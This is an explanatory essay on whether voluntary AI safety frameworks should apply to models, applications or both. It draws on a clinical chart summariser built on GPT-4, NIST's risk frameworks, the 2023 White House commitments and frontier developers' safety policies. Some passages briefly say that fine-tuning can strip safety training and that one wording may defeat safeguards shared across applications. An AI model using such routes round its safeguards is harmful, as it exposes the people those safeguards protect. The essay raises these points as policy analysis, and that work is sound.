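# Whether voluntary AI safety frameworks should apply to models, to applications, or to both

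## Models, applications and the unit of a voluntary framework

A voluntary AI safety framework is a set of safety practices that an organisation adopts without being legally required to. Some companies write their own, and governments, standards bodies and industry groups write them for others to adopt. Typical practices are testing an AI product for faulty or dangerous behaviour, adding protections, and naming someone responsible for the result. Whoever drafts a framework has to decide what these practices apply to, which is the framework's *unit*. The unit can be the trained model, a product built on it, both, or the company.

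The choice is difficult because few AI products now come from a single maker. A handful of companies train large models that can do many things, and thousands of others build on them. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify OpenAI's models, grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, 2025).

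### One clinical product, three organisations

A doctor seeing a new patient may have years of notes to read, and several US health systems now use AI to summarise them. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) studied one such tool at UC San Diego Health. OpenAI trained the underlying model, GPT-4, and Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, connected it to patient records. In August and September 2024, UC San Diego Health had ten physicians try the tool on recent records as a safety check before deployment.

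OpenAI is the *developer* here, the company that trains the model. It knows what went into the training and how the model performed on its own tests, and it controls the trained network. It knows very little about any particular clinic. GPT-4 is a *general-purpose model*, one that can do many tasks and go into many products, and Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the makers of such models will find many final uses hard or impossible to foresee. (A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time. Each framework draws that line differently.)

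Epic is a *downstream developer*, a company that adapts another company's model or builds an application on it. Its tool read three kinds of notes and sent them to GPT-4 with a single fixed instruction. The notes and summary together could not exceed 8,192 tokens, the word fragments used to measure text for such models. Epic can rewrite the instruction without changing GPT-4, but it cannot look far into the model. Williams and colleagues explain that a downstream developer with partial knowledge and limited access may weaken a model's protections without noticing. They cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data weakened those protections.

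The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts an application into use. It knows its patients, its doctors' habits and what follows from a wrong summary. It can decide who gets the tool, train them, insist on checks against the original notes, or switch the tool off. It could not change Epic's instruction. Yet the physician, as Kahl and colleagues note, has to verify the summary and would be liable for acting on an error in it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same gap in general terms: users best understand what they will do with an AI product, and so what a failure would cost, but may know nothing of limitations that somebody further back in the chain has found. (That work uses "deployer" for the firm that adapts the model, so the word needs checking from one document to the next.)

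The physicians left written comments on 147 summaries. They reported missing information 46 times, trouble with the token ceiling 27 times, and invented or erroneous content 5 times. One summary confused moderate with severe narrowing of a heart valve. Some information was missing because the token ceiling kept notes from reaching the model. Emergency and primary care physicians also look for different things in a record, but the same instruction was used for both. In other cases, the model processed a note containing the fact, such as a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, but left it out of the summary. Ten physicians at one health system make a small sample, and newer models accept far longer inputs, so the counts are weak evidence about today's tools. However, control over what a summary includes is still divided between the model's developer and the people who build the application.

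Finding the source of a fault takes deliberate work. *CLR-voyance* (2026) describes a five-month hospital pilot of a note-drafting tool in which researchers sorted failures by whether they came from the input, the instructions or the model's ability. After they fixed the input and instruction problems, a model they had trained further on the hospitals' own notes still failed on passages that required clinical reasoning. Such sorting matters for a product's *risk profile*, which is how its risk is distributed across kinds of harm, likelihood, severity and source.

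One organisation can also hold several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which both develops models and runs a chatbot. Duke University's health system combines roles at the other end of the chain. Its innovation institute used OpenAI models to build Scout, a tool that searches and summarises patient records, and its own clinicians use the tool. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 clinicians testing a discharge summary task found the model misreading doses described in prose and adding them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. Duke fixed this by instructing Scout to copy medication details word for word and do no dose arithmetic, first in that task and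 later in the instructions that apply to all users. The fix did not change the model, and no faulty output had entered a patient's chart. At UC San Diego the same fix would have had to go through Epic.

### Where the model stops

People use "model" and "system" almost interchangeably in everyday speech, and official documents are not much more consistent. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms, but only 43 of an AI model, many of which just describe a model as part of a system. They propose their own definitions, which are precise enough to use. A *model* consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to compute with them. A *system* consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts.

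On this test, Epic's fixed instruction is part of the system, and so is a database from which a tool retrieves notes. An *application* is a system used for a particular purpose by particular users. GPT-4 with an instruction and an interface is a system, and it becomes an application when someone offers it to emergency physicians for reading charts.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, makes it harder to separate the model from the application. A downstream developer who fine-tunes a model changes its parameters and therefore the model itself. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can then cleanly determine whose work caused which of the product's behaviours.

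Two disputes that Sun and colleagues discuss show why the boundary between model and application matters. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model because components they had added drew out the obscene output. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023, partly over personal data used in training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures for users. This remedy applied to the system, but at least part of the complaint concerned the model, where the data may have remained embedded.

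### What gives a voluntary framework force

A company can leave a voluntary framework whenever it likes. Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance and withdrew the promise in 2025, citing competition. Still, "voluntary" describes how an organisation comes to adopt the practices, and once it has adopted them, consequences can come from several sources.

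Customers are one source of pressure on AI suppliers. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the certification covers a hospital's governance and monitoring, not individual AI products. The accompanying playbooks from the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, include guidance on managing third parties. A hospital that follows them has a reason to ask a supplier such as Epic for test results before signing a contract, and a supplier that wants the contract has a reason to produce them. Insurers could exert similar pressure by tying cover to named practices, but this pressure looks weak at present because AI insurance, though available, is hard to get, according to an April 2026 headline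 in Corporate Compliance Insights.

A plaintiff in a negligence case must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. According to an analysis in Lawfare, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of this. Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* finds that courts already use the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to define the standard of care. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that plaintiffs may also present a company's internal AI policies and aspirational public statements as duties that the company set for itself and failed to meet. Negligence liability applies only after someone has been harmed, and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers such liability inadequate for governing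 the most advanced AI and perverse in some of its effects.

A public promise can bind a company before any injury occurs. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose product drafts clinical summaries, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Four major Texas hospitals gave it patient data relying on its claims, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). The state's attorney general alleged that the product was less accurate than advertised. The settlement involved no payment but set requirements for the company's future marketing, and the state needed no new AI law to obtain it, as Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* notes. Because the promise concerned the finished product, the attorney general could compare it with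 what the hospitals received. A statement about the base model's general accuracy would have been much less useful for that comparison.

Legislators may later draw on a voluntary standard when writing laws. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Colorado, Texas, California, New York and Montana have all done so in different ways. Some of the provisions give a legal defence to those who comply. Wildeford compares this process to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before regulators built formal rules on them. In such cases, the drafters' early decision to cover models, applications or both may carry over into law.

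### Five parts that change with the unit

Five parts of a framework depend on its unit: the trigger for a duty, the person responsible for it, the test, the safeguard (a measure inside or around the model that lowers risk) and the time of review. For the clinical summariser, they might look like this.

| Part | Duties on the model | Duties on the application |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model passes a set amount of training computation or level of ability | Somebody puts a model to use in patient care |
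| Person responsible | The developer, OpenAI | The downstream developer and the deployer, Epic and the hospital |
| Test | General tests of ability and behaviour | Comparison of summaries with the patients' records |
| Safeguard | Further training of the model | A revised instruction, links to source notes, a doctor's check |
| Moment of review | Before the release of a new model | Before use on patients, and again when the model, instruction or users change |

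Actual rules and proposals differ widely in what triggers their requirements. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Under such a rule, whether a clinical summariser is covered depends on its base model, regardless of how the hospital uses it. Duke's internal rules for reusable Scout tasks depend instead on how widely a task is used. A task that one clinician uses alone needs no evidence beyond Scout's own approval. For up to about five users, the task must score above 85% on accuracy, completeness and relevance when the local team evaluates it in at least five patient cases. For about six to twenty users, the team must grade at least 30 runs and also assess safety. Use across the health system requires formal approval and continuing automated checks. By August 2026, two of 752 saved tasks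 had completed that last step. Yeh and colleagues call the thresholds pragmatic and acknowledge that they lacked independent validation.

Responsibility is easiest to assign when a framework applies to the model, because one company trained it. If the framework applies to the application, the duties must fall on Epic, the hospital or both, and their roles can change. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that under the EU AI Act a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose is legally treated as its provider.

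Who can run a test depends on the resources it requires. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that flags omissions in AI-written hospital summaries. The tool learned from 5,000 admissions which facts clinicians had thought worth including, and it checks each new summary against the patient's notes. In a review of 25 admissions, at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 of the flagged omissions per summary as meaningful. OpenAI could not run this test on Epic's product without the hospital's records. Hospitals, however, are badly placed to test whether the same model could help somebody build a weapon.

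Some safeguards belong in the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers can stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than many downstream firms could by each adding an overlapping filter. Duke's ban on dose arithmetic, by contrast, belongs in the application, because it makes sense for a discharge summary but would make the same model less useful to a pharmacology student. Even safeguards built into the model may not last downstream, since fine-tuning can remove safety training at fairly low cost, as Williams and colleagues report.

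A review before release gives the developer a clear date, but an application has no such end point, because a supplier can replace the base model, and doctors can find new uses, long after the hospital has approved the tool. Duke logs every run of a saved task, so it can reassess the task after a model change and trace the users a defect may have affected. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), based on assessments by staff at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London, notes that little guidance exists on monitoring such tools after deployment, including for drift in the model's behaviour.

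### The answers on offer

Most of the writers who defend a particular unit have legislation in mind, but the drafters of voluntary frameworks choose from the same list.

- **Models.** Advocates of this answer want the burden to rest on developers, so that everyone else can use the technology freely, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, summarise the position.
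- **Applications.** Wang and colleagues would attach duties to uses and their consequences, and would resort to technical properties of models only in narrow circumstances.
- **Both.** The EU AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers, and Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study what happens when only one layer carries them.
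- **The company.** Ball and Ramakrishnan would direct duties at the large firms that build the most powerful systems, which a regulator could identify by, for example, their yearly spending on AI research and development.

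## Risk profiles in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* applies to AI systems in the settings where people use them. NIST published it in January 2023 under a 2020 act of Congress and meant it for organisations of any size in any industry. The framework sets no pass mark, so each organisation decides how much risk it will accept. It describes the work that should accompany that decision.

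### The four functions

NIST divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which are broken down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. A hospital would apply them to a tool like the San Diego summariser roughly as follows.

Governing concerns the organisation more than any one tool. The hospital writes its policies, lists the AI systems it runs, trains its staff and makes senior executives responsible for decisions about risk. It also plans what to do if a supplier's product fails and how to retire a tool safely.

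To map the risks, staff write down what the tool is for, who will use it, which laws and professional norms apply, and which parts come from outside suppliers. They would also record that emergency and primary care physicians look for different facts. They should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to use AI for the job.

Organizations using the framework then measure the risks they have mapped, starting with the most significant, in conditions similar to actual use. NIST recommends involving people who did not build the system and keeping a written record of any risk that cannot be measured. To manage the risks, organizations rank them and decide whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. A hospital using an AI tool, for example, tells users what risk remains, monitors the tool in service and keeps a way to switch it off.

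### Why NIST begins with the use

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Both depend on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. An invented sentence in a newsletter draft takes an editor a minute to fix, while the same sentence in a discharge letter could change a patient's treatment. The chance that somebody catches the error also differs.

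NIST gives further reasons for starting with how a system is used. How much risk people will accept depends on the application, and laboratory measurements may not match results in operation. Deployers may also not realise that their use carries different risks from those the developer had in mind.

The framework treats a model as one part of a larger system. Organisations that use the framework should map the risks of third-party components and monitor any pre-trained model they build on. A company that only trains models can also follow it, but has to guess at much of the context needed to map risks.

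The framework is weaker on who should act. NIST writes that everyone involved shares responsibility for a trustworthy system, but it does not assign specific tests to specific organisations. OpenAI, Epic and a hospital could all follow the framework in good faith while each assumed that another had checked how the model handles drug doses. NIST also left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work, so the 2023 text is based on consultation and expert judgement rather than evidence that it reduces harm.

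### Profiles for a use, a sector or a technology

A NIST profile is a document that adapts the framework to particular circumstances. (A product's risk profile, by contrast, is the distribution of its risks.) Use-case profiles cover one setting or application, and NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples. Temporal profiles compare an organisation's current practice with its target to help it plan how to close the gap. Cross-sectoral profiles cover models, applications or business activities common to many industries.

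The cross-sectoral type gave NIST a way to bring general-purpose models into a framework built around uses. In July 2024 it published a companion document on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. This document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is better known as the Generative AI Profile, or NIST AI 600-1. It covers 12 risks and places risk at three levels:

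- an individual model or system,
- an application, meaning a specific use,
- the wider "ecosystem" beyond any single system or organisation.

One ecosystem risk is "algorithmic monoculture", in which many employers or lenders rely on the same model, so one weakness can make all their decisions fail together. An employer would not find this risk by testing its own product, and the developer might not find it by testing the model, because the risk depends on how many organisations use the model.

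In a footnote, NIST also suggests a way to sort the 12 risks by where they come from.

| Origin | Risks |
|---|---|
| Technical faults in the model | Confident false statements ("confabulation"); dangerous or violent recommendations; bias and overly uniform output; untraceable third-party components; loss of privacy |
| Misuse by people | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; disinformation; obscene or abusive content; over-reliance and other poor interactions between people and AI; loss of privacy |
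| Effects on society | Environmental damage; infringement of intellectual property; loss of privacy |

This sorting does not settle whether a framework should apply to models, applications, or both. Confabulation is in the first row because it follows from how models generate text, but NIST's example is a false patient summary that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, which can happen only when a model is used in medical care. Over-reliance is in the second row, although a doctor who trusts a fluent summary has hardly misused it, and the interface may encourage that trust. Privacy appears in all three rows. NIST presents the scheme as only one possible way to sort the risks and notes that some belong in more than one row.

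The profile's suggested actions are more helpful, because NIST links them to particular risks and to the kinds of work people do. Some suit developers, who should have a plan, before building a highly capable model, for testing whether people could misuse it for weapons or cyberattacks. Others suit buyers, such as assessing suppliers according to the intended use. Organisations should also consider recording which underlying model and version each generative AI system they run uses. This connects the model and application levels, because a hospital with such a record could find every affected tool when a developer reports a fault in a model.

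### Revisions up to December 2026

NIST's next planned profile is for a sector. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, NIST released a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will guide infrastructure operators, who are usually deployers, towards specific practices.

A separate draft, the Cyber AI Profile, adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) says that NIST expects organisations to use the profile alongside the AI Risk Management Framework. The draft also covers attackers who use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of phishing messages made more convincing by deepfakes. A company can suffer such an attack without using any AI, so duties attached to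 its own models and applications would not address this risk.

The *Cyber SI Profile*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), appears to be the same project under a newer name. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) explains that "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US administration is trying to substitute for "artificial intelligence". The new term does not limit the guidance to superhuman systems.

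NIST is also renaming the main framework. On 9 December 2026 it released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment, with the same four functions (NIST, 2026). gHale reports that the draft keeps the core recommendations and is meant to be easier to use. It responds to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which, according to NIST, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In version 1.0, one of the six categories under the govern function concerns workforce diversity. A government can therefore narrow the harms that a framework addresses without changing the unit it applies to.

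### The case that model-level rules are broad but shallow

Wang and colleagues make the fullest argument for attaching duties to uses. They begin with older AI tools built for a single kind of task, such as scoring job applicants, borrowers or tenants. These tools all inform decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation. One set of rules can therefore cover them all and still be specific.

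A general-purpose model has no such common function. When a company uses it to write children's stories, the concerns are suitable content and the rights of other authors. In legal drafting they are invented citations and client confidentiality, and in programming they are security flaws. Each use has a distinct risk profile. A rule that applies to the model has to fit all of them, so its drafters must leave out the details that make each use risky. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Such rules rely on technical properties, such as the model's size or the computation used in training, which are easy to measure but are often poor indicators of harm.

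Testing the model more thoroughly does not fully solve the problem. Developers often test general abilities with multiple-choice questions that bear little resemblance to real work, and changing the instructions or training the model further can alter the results. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to assess whether a model could reasonably cause or enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that such an assessment leaves out how users and organisations behave.

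They also warn that companies can design around technical definitions. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. A framework based on training computation has a similar weakness, since developers can make a model more capable after training.

The argument is conceptual, and no experiment compares the two kinds of rule. It is strongest against rules based on size or computation, and weaker against a duty to test a model for one named ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, because that test addresses a specific danger even though it is applied to the model.

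A second legal analysis, *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), also starts from the variety of uses but reaches a different conclusion. It compares general-purpose models to a Swiss army knife, whose maker cannot foresee every use. It agrees that no single detailed rule will work, but it would require both developers and users to run their own risk management. NIST's framework describes much the same approach in voluntary form. The variety of uses is therefore a good reason not to write one detailed standard for every model, but it does not excuse developers from all duties.

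### Capabilities that every product inherits

The reply to Wang and colleagues is that some dangers would not show up in any individual product. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a note summariser, a homework tutor and a programming assistant built on it would all inherit that ability. The companies that make them test for omissions, wrong answers and faulty code, because those failures matter to their customers. They have little reason to ask about pathogens, and few would have the expertise to judge the answers, so all three products could pass their tests without anyone noticing the danger.

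The Generative AI Profile supports part of this reply. NIST describes the models underneath many products as possible "bottlenecks", or single points of failure. NIST is discussing bias and uniform output, but a dangerous ability can spread from a model to products in the same way.

An application may not expose every ability it inherits from its model. A clinical tool that sends the model only patient notes and a fixed instruction gives an attacker little opportunity to misuse those abilities compared with an open-ended chat window. NIST therefore recommends monitoring both how AI tools could help plan an attack and what data and other tools they can access. The first is mainly the model developer's responsibility, while the second depends on how others build the system.

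The danger can also grow when the model changes but the application stays the same. In July 2024 NIST cited research in which the language models of the time gave little more help with biological attacks than a search engine did, a finding that may not hold for later models. A hospital that replaces its base model needs a new assessment even if its doctors notice no difference, and it will depend on the developer for most of that assessment. Companies that set capability thresholds for their models likewise reason that a more capable model can be more dangerous.

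Wang and colleagues concede more to this reply than their slogan suggests. They accept technical rules as a last resort under three conditions:

- rules about uses are demonstrably impractical,
- the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology,
- the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs.

They draw a comparison with nuclear safety, where governments control materials and facilities because acting after a meltdown would be too late. They see a possible parallel in AI that helps novices make biological weapons or experts make deadlier ones. The main disagreement is over how many risks meet these conditions.

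The risk profiles also extend beyond the AI industry. An attacker with good instructions still needs biological materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so suppliers who screen orders may stop an attack that an AI company missed. A framework that covers only models and applications leaves those suppliers out.

### A worked example with ordinary errors

In a hypothetical example, a model makes an error in 2 of every 1,000 tasks. A drafting tool built on it runs 1,000,000 tasks a year, and each error does 1 unit of harm. A clinical tool built on the same model runs 10,000 tasks a year, and each error does 200 units of harm.

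| | Drafting tool | Clinical tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 2,000 | 20 | 2,020 |
| Harm with no new safeguard | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Harm if the developer halves the model's error rate | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Harm if a clinical check catches 90% of errors | 2,000 | 400 | 2,400 |
| Harm with both measures | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |

The drafting tool produces 99% of the errors, but the clinical tool causes two-thirds of the harm. A developer that counted only errors would focus on the wrong product. The clinical check prevents more harm than halving the error rate would, even though the errors originate in the model and the check leaves the drafting tool unchanged.

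The fraction of total harm that a check in one application removes is the application's share of the harm multiplied by the fraction of errors the check catches. Here the application accounts for two-thirds of the harm and the check catches 90% of errors, so it removes 60% of the harm, compared with 50% for the improvement to the model. If the check caught only 75% of errors, the two measures would be equally effective. If no application accounted for more than half of the harm, no single check could reduce harm more than halving the model's error rate would.

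The result also depends on the value given to a clinical error. If that value is below 125 units, improving the model does more good. A company has to set the value before it can compare the options, and by adding up the harms it accepts that enough minor annoyances can equal an injury to a patient. The developer knows too little about the clinic to set the value alone.

In practice, the model may have different error rates in the two tools, since instructions and further training affect its performance. The two measures may also interact. NIST warns that people may rely too heavily on AI as it becomes more reliable. If the better model made doctors less careful, so that they caught only 60% of errors, total harm with both measures would be 1,800 instead of 1,200. That is still lower than with either measure alone, but the hospital would need to keep testing its check after the model improved.

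### Catastrophic misuse through fifty applications

Suppose the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and 50 applications give access to it. Each application has its own safeguard, which has a 99% chance of holding for a year, independently of the others. The probability that all 50 hold is 0.99^50, or about 61%. That leaves about a 39% chance that at least one fails, and one failure may be enough to allow a catastrophe.

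To raise the overall probability to 99%, each application's safeguard would need about a 99.98% chance of holding. Fifty companies, some of them small, are unlikely to manage that. A single safeguard in the model with a 99% chance of holding would achieve the same overall probability. If it worked independently of the 50 application safeguards, the combined chance of a breach would fall to about 0.4%.

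Independence is a doubtful assumption. The applications share a model and may share a supplier's filter, so a form of words that gets past one safeguard may get past them all. NIST's concern about monocultures is that common dependence makes such correlated failures more likely. The effect on the arithmetic is surprising:

- If all 50 safeguards always hold or fail together, the probability that all hold rises to 0.99.
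- If half of each application's 1% risk comes from a shared weakness and half from independent local faults, it is about 0.77.
- If no two safeguards ever fail in the same year, it falls to 0.50.

Assuming independence therefore gives a rather pessimistic estimate of the chance of any breach but an optimistic estimate of its size. The average number of failed safeguards is 0.5 per year in every case. If failures are independent, only one application fails in about 77% of the years with any failure, and its owner can shut it down. If the cause is fully shared, all 50 applications fail at once, and none of their owners can repair the fault in the model.

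The 99% figure may also be too generous, because attackers can try many applications and pick the weakest. An average across 50 companies is a poor measure of the risk at the one that neglected its safeguard. A safeguard in the model would protect that company's customers too, but if it failed, it would fail for every application that relied on it. Model developers and application builders therefore both have reason to add protection, preferably with different methods so that one trick does not defeat both.

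### Cause, severity, reversibility and who sees the harm

Who can remove a fault depends on whether its cause is shared or local. The developer can correct a fault in the model once for all the products that have it, but could do nothing about an instruction that Epic wrote. Even a shared fault may do most of its damage in one place, as in the clinical example, and a local check can then be the better first step.

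Severe harm favours duties on the model when people can reach the same danger through many applications and one failure is enough to cause the harm. Severity alone is not a sufficient reason for such duties. In the first example, the clinical errors were the severe ones, but the best single measure was a check in the clinic.

Whether a harm can be reversed affects when a safeguard must work more than whether it should apply to the model or the application. A company can correct mistakes in newsletter drafts and then adjust the tool, but a safeguard against a weapon or a fatal dose must work before the harm occurs. This suggests testing a model for weapons risks before the developer releases it, and checking a drug dose before a nurse gives it, which only the hospital can do. When catastrophic risks are present, NIST advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely until they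 can manage those risks.

Hospitals and developers also see different parts of the harm. A doctor can check a summary against the patient's notes, but the developer is better placed to notice rare faults. An error that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would appear about once a year in the clinical tool and about 100 times a year in the drafting tool. In the clinical tool, it would look like bad luck. The developer could spot the pattern only if its customers reported errors or let it examine their records. Victims of misuse may have no connection with either company.

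A framework could require deployers to report what they see and developers to respond, but US voluntary guidance has not yet settled who should do what. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists these areas for future work: collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users.

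## Frontier model commitments from 2023 to company safety frameworks

NIST starts from how people use a system and does not specify who should act. The safety commitments that the largest AI developers began making in 2023 instead start from the most powerful models and name the companies that should act.

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, which they intended to keep until regulation covered the same issues. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A new model would have to surpass models such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2.

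The clause exempted every model then on the market, including GPT-4, which was later used to summarise patient notes in San Diego. A company that was catching up could also release a model as capable as GPT-4, and see thousands of products built on it, without having to take any of the model-specific steps, because the model did not advance the frontier.

Several of the eight promises concerned systems or the company itself.

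| Promise | What it attaches to |
|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities and misuse, with outside help | Models or systems, with a full testing programme for major releases of new models |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | The company |
| Protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft | The model |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | Systems |
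| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | Publicly available systems |
| Publish abilities, limits and suitable uses | Models or systems, with a report for each significant model release |
| Research bias, privacy and other social risks | The company |
| Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | The company |

The commitment on sound and images comes closest to covering a finished product, though it excludes content that people can readily recognise as artificial, such as an assistant's default voice. The testing commitment also covers more than the trained model, since companies had to consider tool use and the control of physical equipment. But none of the eight commitments assigned tasks specifically to firms that built applications on another company's model, or to organisations that put those applications into use.

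When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the threshold for the model-specific promises, which now covered models more powerful than the best one the signing company had produced. This brought in companies whose models trailed the leaders. It also meant that the promises could cover one company's model but not another's equally capable model, depending on what each company had built before.

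### What sixteen signatories could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. The promise on model weights, for instance, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it.

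For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, the researchers manually searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024, supplementing this with an AI search tool. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and gave a company a point only if a document showed that it had done what the indicator described.

OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, or 8 of a possible 48 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned those 8 points between them, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

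A score of zero is weaker evidence of bad security than it looks, because only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scores also do not measure whether the promises changed companies' behavior, since a company could earn points for work it would have done anyway.

Some of the zero scores arise because the commitments were written around models. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out that a few signatories largely do not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights fits them poorly. The researchers recommend writing commitments for a named layer of the supply chain and stating which companies belong to it. A software firm that builds on other companies' models could then promise something it controls, such as testing its product before sale.

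### From a threat scenario to a release decision

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to write and publish their own protocols for finding and reducing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea of such protocols in 2023, and Anthropic released the first version of its own that September.

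Most of these documents follow the same sequence. The developer first describes a *threat scenario*, a plausible route from the model to a catastrophe. In one of Meta's scenarios, which concerns biological weapons, a small group with little or moderate skill learns to carry out complex laboratory work. The other common scenarios are attacks on computer systems and the automation of AI research.

The developer then sets a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because, if OpenAI compared each model only with its predecessor, a long series of small increases might never reach the threshold.

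The next step is to evaluate the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate steps in acquiring a pathogen, and used a published set of biology questions. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but judged the resulting risk to be low.

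When a model crosses the threshold, the developer must protect its weights from theft and restrict what users can obtain from the deployed model. Anthropic's measures against chemical and biological misuse include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers, with exemptions for trusted users. Much of this protection is part of the system around the model, so a developer can meet a duty triggered by a test of the model without changing the model itself.

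The release decision comes last. OpenAI says an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders then decide. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. At the "Critical" level, where a model could open entirely new routes to severe harm, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

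### Where three frameworks leave the single model

Anthropic's early policy tied each threshold to a fixed set of protections, called an AI Safety Level. The company promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and now argues that the overall risk depends on every developer and that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to alone.

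This is a loss of commitment, whatever one thinks of the reasoning. It also changes the unit of assessment, because Anthropic's old promise depended on whether its own models were acceptably safe, while the new policy lets the company consider what competitors are doing. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

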